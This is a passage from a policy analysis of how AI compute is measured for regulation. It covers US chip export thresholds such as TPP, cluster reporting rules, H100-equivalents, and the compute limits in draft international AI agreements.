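By then the government had changed its mind about the H20. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The chip had not changed between April and July. The April limits rested on a sound technical point about memory, but officials decided whether to enforce them based on trade policy.

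### The H200 and the 2026 rule

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made it easier to license much faster chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

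| | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Eligible for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The H200 is an H100 with better memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. Its total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the 2023 limit, and its links are faster than the 2022 limit allowed. The new rule set its limits just above the specifications of chips that already existed. The MI325X, for example, is less than 1% below the TPP limit.

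The wording shows that BIS had learned from its earlier rules. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared are eligible, so a company cannot design a new chip to fit the limits. The definition of memory bandwidth includes memory outside the chip's package, and if an applicant leaves a connection to memory out of its link bandwidth, it must include that connection in its memory bandwidth. An applicant must disclose the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power, although only TPP and memory bandwidth have limits. It must also explain any changes since the chip went on sale, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications.

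The rule also limits the total TPP of each product that a company sends to China and Macau to half the total it has shipped to American customers. Because every unit of a product has the same TPP, this is equivalent to capping the number of chips. If the cap had covered all products together, a company could have sent 6.7 H20s in place of each H200, which would have benefited anyone who wanted chips for inference.

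### A new line each time

Each measure captured a real limit on what a chip can do. But the rules set exact thresholds, and Nvidia usually kept its products just below them.

| Rule | What it measured | Limit | What China could still buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and links together | 4,800 and 600 GB/s | H800: 15,824 and about 530 GB/s |
| October 2023 | TPP and density | 2,400, or 1,600 with a density of 3.2 | H20: 2,368 with a density of 2.9 |
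| December 2024 | Bandwidth density of separate HBM | 2 GB/s per square millimetre | HBM inside an H20 |
| April 2025 | Memory and links | 1,400 GB/s for memory | RTX 6000D: 1,398 GB/s |

Any numerical limit will have some chip just under it, so a rule should be judged by how much a buyer loses by accepting that chip. The H800 reduced a developer's training speed by perhaps 10% to 20%, while the H20 had 85% less arithmetic speed but no reduction in memory or links. The 2022 rule was weak because it allowed chips with full arithmetic speed whenever one other specification was low enough. The 2023 rule restricted arithmetic speed regardless of the chip's other specifications, which made it stronger for training but unable to restrict inference.

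The effect of a rule with several measures also depends on how it combines them. If a chip needs a licence only when it exceeds all the limits, as in 2022, a designer can avoid the requirement by reducing one measure, and will choose the one that customers miss least. If exceeding any one limit is enough, as in April 2025, the designer has to keep every measure within its limit. That makes the rule harder to avoid but extends it to many more ordinary products.

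### Defining a cluster

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold for whole clusters rather than single chips. Harned explains in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that a company had to report a cluster if it was in a single data centre, had network connections of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second.

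The order did not specify a number format. The number of chips that reached the threshold therefore depended on which peak speed the owner used:

| Chip and format | Peak speed in trillions | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 51,000 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | About 4,000 | 25,000 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 35,000 | 2,900 |

A company with 70,000 H100s would have had to report its cluster if it counted 8-bit operations, but not if it counted 16-bit ones. The rule's phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest format available. Under that reading, the reporting threshold is 51,000 H100s, or about 25,000 if the company also counts the doubling in speed from sparsity. On Nvidia's newest chips, 4-bit arithmetic is almost nine times as fast as 16-bit. A threshold in TPP would have avoided this confusion, because the definition of TPP settles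 which format to use and how to treat sparsity.

The network test had less effect. Every H100 in a typical AI cluster has its own 400 Gbit/s connection, so a limit of 100 Gbit/s excluded only machines that nobody would use to train a large model. The single-data-centre test mattered more, because a company could have put 60,000 H100s at each of two sites and, if it counted 16-bit operations, reported neither. The evidence on distant sites shows that those 120,000 chips could still have trained one model.

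The order also combined its two thresholds in a provision on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Harned points out that it applied to a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the defined size. A cluster of 29,000 H100s falls below that size, with a peak of 5.7 × 10^19 operations per second even in 8-bit arithmetic, but it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days. The provision would not have covered that run, even though the model passed the training threshold. The hardware condition narrowed the rule without making it better at identifying powerful models.

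Two later proposals changed the definition. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used the same figures for speed and networking, but as Harned notes, it did not require the machines to be in one data centre. The same month, BIS proposed a rule for regular reporting under the executive order. It also dropped the single-site condition, raised the network speed to more than 300 Gbit/s, and would have required companies to calculate capacity without sparsity. It still did not specify a number format, so a company with 70,000 H100s could not have told whether they met the threshold.

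The proposed rule would have counted two sites as one cluster if a fast enough fibre link connected them. It would therefore have covered ordinary training across sites, but not low-communication training, in which sites exchange updates only occasionally over slow links. Google DeepMind's experiment with four regions, for example, used connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, far below the limit.

Neither version had much time to prove itself. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the reporting rule.

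### Counting rented chips

Until November 2026, US export rules covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not an export. In May, guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company in any country. But the same company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia without a licence.

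According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will supply "significant" computing power (more than 12 million TPP in total) to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

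In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), The Next Web reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

Twelve million TPP is a low threshold by the standards of frontier training. It equals 758 H100s, less than 1% of the 101,000 that the executive order's threshold implied in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s had about 32 million TPP. With 758 H100s at 40% utilisation, a Chinese company could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3 needed, and 9.5 × 10^24 in a year, nearly as much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed. TPP measures speed, so the rule applies equally to a customer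 who rents the chips for a week and one who keeps them for a year.

The threshold adds up the TPP of different chips, and equal totals can represent very different machines:

| Up to 12 million TPP of | H100 | H200 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 758 | 758 | 85 |
| Peak speed in the shortest format | 1.5 × 10^18 (8-bit) | 1.5 × 10^18 (8-bit) | 3.0 × 10^18 (4-bit) |
| Total memory | 61 TB | 107 TB | 24 TB |
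| Total memory bandwidth | 2,500 TB/s | 3,600 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |

The Rubin chips would be the best choice for training, since they can do twice as many operations per second as the H100s, and 72 of the 85 would fit in one rack with very fast links. The H200s would be best for generating text, with more than twice the memory bandwidth of the Rubin chips. (The Rubin figures use the 4-bit speed that Nvidia lists for training. Nvidia lists 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference, and by that measure a single rack of 72 would exceed the threshold.)

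Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers chips in the categories BIS defines by TPP and density, but not separately sold HBM. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just outside those categories, so a data centre could apparently rent out any number of H20s to Chinese customers. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are also exempt, according to Stan. A company could run a recommendation system and train a language model on the same chips, so this exemption depends on how customers use the hardware, which TPP does not measure.

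BIS tried to stop operators from dividing a large cluster into small ones. The threshold applies to "linked data centers" as a group. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate their computing for Chinese customers from the rest. A customer could also rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. The 7,500 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, less whatever the customer lost by splitting the run into ten groups.

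If that customer used low-communication training, its software would connect the ten sites even though the operators had not. It is unclear whether the sites would then count as linked data centres, or how an operator would know. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

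## Whether a better unit would solve the problem

A limit of 12 million TPP allows 758 H100s or 85 Rubin chips, and the two sets would be good at different jobs. A unit that described chips more fully might avoid this problem. Analysts and companies have proposed several, but units that match real performance more closely are usually harder to check.

### Four tests for a unit

A regulator needs a unit that passes four tests:

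- It tracks what the rule is about, such as the ability to train a large model.
- Outsiders can check it.
- Designers and owners can't easily lower the figure while keeping that ability.
- It keeps its meaning as hardware changes.

In defending training compute, Heim and Koessler look for similar features, including whether it can be verified externally and resists circumvention. It is hard to design a unit that lasts through hardware generations. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) points out that US export controls have gone through three main units since 1991. The one adopted in 2006 emphasised 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly uses, and regulators revised the current one, TPP, soon after introducing it.

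The table applies the tests to four candidates.

| Unit | Tracks what matters | Outsiders can check it | Hard to design around | Lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | For training, but not for running models | Yes, from a count of chips | For training | Only if the rule fixes a number format |
| H100-equivalents | Same as peak FLOP/s | Yes, from a count of chips | For training | Less well as newer chips differ from the H100 |
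| Measured performance | Very well, for the workload tested | Only by running the test | No, because an owner can run the test badly | No, because software and workloads change |
| Separate figures for arithmetic, memory and links | Yes, with suitable limits | Mostly | Yes, if exceeding any one limit is enough | Each limit needs updating |

### How Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is peak speed on a more intuitive scale. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, uses this formula:

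H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip / peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that the major labs now use it widely. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, its *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit speed. Epoch calls the H100-equivalent an imperfect proxy based on the chips' specifications on paper.

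Measuring computing power is an improvement on counting chips. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs for Google in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, because a larger share of the chips were newer models.

Outsiders can also estimate it reasonably well. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's sales from its revenue and typical prices. For the period up to October 2025, it estimated sales of 4.3 million H100s and H200s and 2.5 million Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Nvidia's chief executive put the totals at 4 million and 3 million.

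The method works partly because it leaves out memory. Epoch cannot separate sales of H100s from sales of H200s, so it groups them. This does not distort the total for arithmetic, since both contain the same processor, as the American think tank IFP explains. But the H200 has much more memory, so the same sales data would give a much less certain total for memory.

Changes in chip design also make the H100-equivalent a less reliable unit. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), 16-bit arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while memory bandwidth grew fourfold. A Rubin chip equals about 4 H100s by 16-bit arithmetic, 5.7 by memory bandwidth and 8.8 by total processing performance (TPP). Rubin chips that count as a thousand H100-equivalents by TPP therefore have about a third less memory bandwidth than a thousand H100s.

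### An inventory of 60,000 chips

Suppose a company declares 10,000 H100s and 50,000 H20s. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth, so the choice of measure matters a great deal:

by 16-bit arithmetic: 10,000 + 50,000 × 148/989 ≈ 17,500 H100s

by memory bandwidth: 10,000 + 50,000 × 4.0/3.35 ≈ 69,700 H100s

Other measures give yet more answers.

| Measure | One H20 in H100s | Whole inventory in H100s |
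|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 0.15 | 17,500 |
| Average price in 2024 | 0.43 | 31,600 |
| Rated power | 0.57 | 38,600 |
| Number of chips | 1 | 60,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.19 | 69,700 |
| Memory capacity | 1.20 | 70,000 |

Epoch AI estimates prices of about $28,200 for an H100 and $12,200 for an H20. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's power rating as 700 watts, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20's as 400 watts. Epoch's 8-bit method and TPP both give the same answer as 16-bit arithmetic.

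A rule on training should use 17,500, because large matrix multiplications depend on arithmetic speed. For a rule on running models, 69,700 is better. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which called for a ban on H20 sales to China, puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 for inference, close to the ratio of their bandwidths. The 69,700 figure is still approximate, though. In the earlier example with long conversations, an H20 generated 2.6 times as much text as an H100, and at that rate the inventory would equal 140,000 H100s.

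Neither figure shows whether the chips form one cluster, since both would be the same for 60,000 chips in one hall and for 1,000 chips at each of 60 sites. Even in one hall, the chips together may be slower than the sum of their individual speeds. If the software gave every chip an equal share of a training job and waited for all of them at each step, the H100s would spend most of their time waiting for the slower chips. The 60,000 chips would then do the work of about 9,000 H100s, less than the company's 10,000 H100s could do alone. The operator could avoid this by giving the H100s more of the work or by training in separate groups, but an inspector could not tell from the inventory whether it had.

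### Measuring performance directly

A regulator could instead test how fast the hardware does a standard job. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, fixes the model, the data and the required accuracy, which makes results from different machines comparable. A test like this captures the effects of memory, networks and software as well as arithmetic.

Measured performance can differ greatly from the specifications. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, a paper from a Chinese company, proposes a unit that combines arithmetic, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, links and energy efficiency. Scores calibrated by measurement differed from scores based on datasheets by 74% for AMD's MI300X and 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B. The company is promoting its own unit, and outsiders can't reproduce the calibrated scores from public specifications.

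Evasion is a bigger problem. Chip makers who enter benchmarks want high scores, but an owner trying to stay below a legal limit could deliberately score low by using poor software or badly chosen batches. The regulator would have to run the tests itself, with the best software available, and repeat them as the software improved. The same paper reports that Alibaba raised the share of its GPUs allocated to jobs from 68% to 93% with better scheduling. A software update alone could therefore push a cluster over a limit based on measured performance.

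Choosing a workload is also difficult. SemiAnalysis notes that an H100's inference speed depends on the model, the software, the number format and how quickly each user needs an answer. A regulator would have to specify all four, and the company might use the chips for a different workload.

### One weighted score or several figures

Another approach is to combine the specifications into one score. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* describes a formula that Kohlenberg proposed in May 2026 for clearing compute contracts:

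score = 0.5 × AI chip speed + 0.1 × ordinary processor speed + 0.2 × memory + 0.2 × memory bandwidth

Speeds are in trillions of operations per second, memory in gigabytes and bandwidth in gigabytes per second. An H100 with its accompanying processor scores 1,192.5, which counts as one unit. An H20 with the same processor would score about 905, or 0.76 units, before a further adjustment for how the memory is arranged.

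But bandwidth contributes 670 of the H100's points, mainly because it is measured in gigabytes per second, which gives large numbers. If the formula used terabytes per second with the same weights, the H20 would be worth only 0.20 units, and the same inventory would count as 20,000 H100s instead of about 48,000. Better scaling would stop the choice of measurement unit from affecting the result, but someone would still have to choose the weights, and no single set suits both training and running models.

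Reporting arithmetic, memory and link speeds separately avoids that choice. The regulator can set a limit on whichever figures suit the rule, and an independent laboratory can confirm the specifications, as the US export rule of January 2026 requires. The regulator still needs to know how the owner has connected the chips, which chip specifications don't show.

### Tracking compute in finer detail

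*The case for fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a 2026 proposal, argues that a few headline figures are becoming a poor guide to what AI hardware can do, because new kinds of chip have different bottlenecks and operators get very different output from the same chips. For example, analysts often track total bandwidth to high-bandwidth memory. Groq's chips have none of that memory, so they add nothing to the total, although their on-chip memory is much faster.

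The proposal would replace the single trend line with a separate model for each type of chip. Each model would cover the chip's design, the manufacturing process and how operators use it, and would identify what currently limits that type. This might be low utilisation for a GPU, while for Groq's chips it is partly the small amount of memory on each one.

A regulator could use these models to tell when a limit was going out of date. They would be less useful as the limit itself, since a company needs to know in advance whether a rule applies to it. The framework is meant mainly for monitoring and forecasting, and no detailed method had been published yet. One of its developers also worked on the pause proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which uses FLOP and FLOP/s as its triggers because other measures were too complex.

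A better unit would also be expensive to maintain, because someone would have to model every type of chip and update the model whenever the hardware or software changed. The most useful information would come from companies that have reasons to withhold it. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so it often has to estimate this from their power capacity and spending. Information about utilisation and serving software is probably even more sensitive.

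Some of the data already exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies record chip-hours, network layout and power use for billing and maintenance. H100s also have counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. But one company's records don't cover a customer's work elsewhere, and the counters are meant for debugging, so a determined owner might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

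Ansari also finds that the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical means of verifying the compute totals that developers report. Adding more figures would do little good until regulators can check these simple totals.

### Limits in draft international agreements

Proposals for international agreements on AI mostly use simple units, but they disagree about the limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals that give numbers: the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

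| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

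The highest compute limit among the training bans is a thousand times the lowest. Treating all operations as equal introduces a much smaller error, even including the sixfold penalty extrapolated for training across 10,000 groups. For these bans, choosing the limit therefore matters far more than refining the unit.

The limits in FLOP/s treat chips with the same total speed as interchangeable. A limit of 10^17 FLOP/s allows about 101 H100s or 675 H20s, but the H20s would have eight times as much total memory bandwidth and could run far more copies of a model.

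Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assume less. Their draft requires monitoring if a set of chips exceeds 16 H100s in either arithmetic (253,184 TPP) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Fourteen H20s exceed the memory limit, but it would take 107 to exceed the arithmetic limit. The draft counts chips together if they are at one site, if they have more than 25 Gbit/s between servers, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same job. The last condition would cover low-communication training, however slow the links were.

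They argue that other specifications "matter less" than operations per second, and include memory to prevent illicit distributed training. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters. A limit of that size restricts running models much less than training them, since at one byte per parameter the same memory could hold a model with more than a trillion parameters.

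The hardware limit fits the training limits because 16 H100s, training in 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where training is banned. This stays roughly true for newer chips because the draft limits total TPP. It allows one Rubin chip but not two, and one chip training in 4 bits at the same utilisation would take 1.8 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the draft limited total 16-bit speed instead, it would allow three Rubin chips, which could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven months.

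The draft also counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so switching to a shorter number format does not reduce a model's total.

Finding such small clusters would be very difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts, but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container. The type of chip matters here too, because satellites and power records show electricity use and cooling, not how much arithmetic the chips do. Matching the arithmetic of 10,000 H100s would take about 67,000 H20s, which would draw 27 megawatts for the chips alone, compared with 7 for the H100s.

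### Chips whose work is hard to count in FLOP

FLOP is hardest to apply to neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain. In many designs, artificial neurons send brief signals called spikes only when their inputs trigger them, so the chip does little work when there are few spikes. In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) argue that spikes have no one-to-one equivalent in FLOP, so powerful systems could escape compute thresholds. Some of these chips also keep learning while in use, so training has no clear end at which to calculate a total.

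Their main example is IBM's NorthPole, which generated 73 times as many tokens per unit of energy as an H100. The comparison greatly exaggerates the difference, because NorthPole processed a batch of 28 requests while the H100 processed one at a time, and NorthPole also used numbers with fewer bits. The H100 produced 406 tokens per second at a rated 700 watts, and memory bandwidth probably limited its speed. With a batch of 28, it might have produced nearly 28 times as many, which would reduce NorthPole's advantage to a factor of about 2.6.

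NorthPole's operations are also fairly easy to count. It ran an ordinary language model with 3 billion parameters, which takes about 6 billion operations per token on any chip, so its 28,356 tokens per second required about 1.7 × 10^14 operations per second. These were integer operations, which would count toward the American thresholds if they were part of training but might not count toward the EU's.

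Chips that compute with spikes are a more serious problem for the unit. Kashif and colleagues report that Intel's Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while a GPU uses 10 to 30 millijoules. They suggest that regulators require chip makers to publish the energy used per answer on a standard benchmark. That figure measures efficiency rather than capacity, so a regulator would also need to know how much power the system can use. At one watt, a chip with Loihi's efficiency could recognise 400,000 digits per second, but a regulator could not infer from this how well it would run a language model.

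None of these examples involves training a large model, so neuromorphic chips are not yet a way around frontier thresholds. If that changed, regulators would need a unit that is not based on arithmetic operations.

### Replace the unit or add judgement?

Hawkins and Vuduc propose measuring computation in bits per second, as engineers do for communication. They treat an operation as a channel that turns inputs into outputs, and measure how much information the outputs carry about the inputs. The capacity of the hardware is the largest amount it could process this way. For ordinary digital arithmetic, they suggest an approximation:

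bits per operation ≈ the lesser of total input bits and total output bits

Multiplying two 16-bit numbers into a 32-bit result counts as up to 32 bits, and multiplying two 4-bit numbers into an 8-bit result counts as 8. Random errors reduce the count, and multiplying by a number already known to be zero adds nothing. One unit could therefore cover floating-point, integer and perhaps analogue chips. A reply in verse to the fine-grained tracking proposal recommends the same unit.

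So far Hawkins and Vuduc have worked out the method only for deterministic digital computing. For a rule on training, it also undervalues short formats, as TPP does. A developer could cut a model's total by about three-quarters by switching from 16 bits to 4, with little loss in quality.

The alternative is to keep a crude unit and let officials correct its mistakes. Heim and Koessler accept that tests of a model's abilities, estimates of its risks, and compute adjusted for better algorithms would all track danger more closely than FLOP. But all three are harder to measure, so they keep compute as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as serving different purposes, and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute.

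Officials can also use judgement to keep a unit up to date. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

The drawback is that companies can't predict such decisions, and officials may make them for other reasons. For example, the US government restricted the H20 in 2025 and relented within months. A better unit would have made no difference, because officials already knew what the chip could do.
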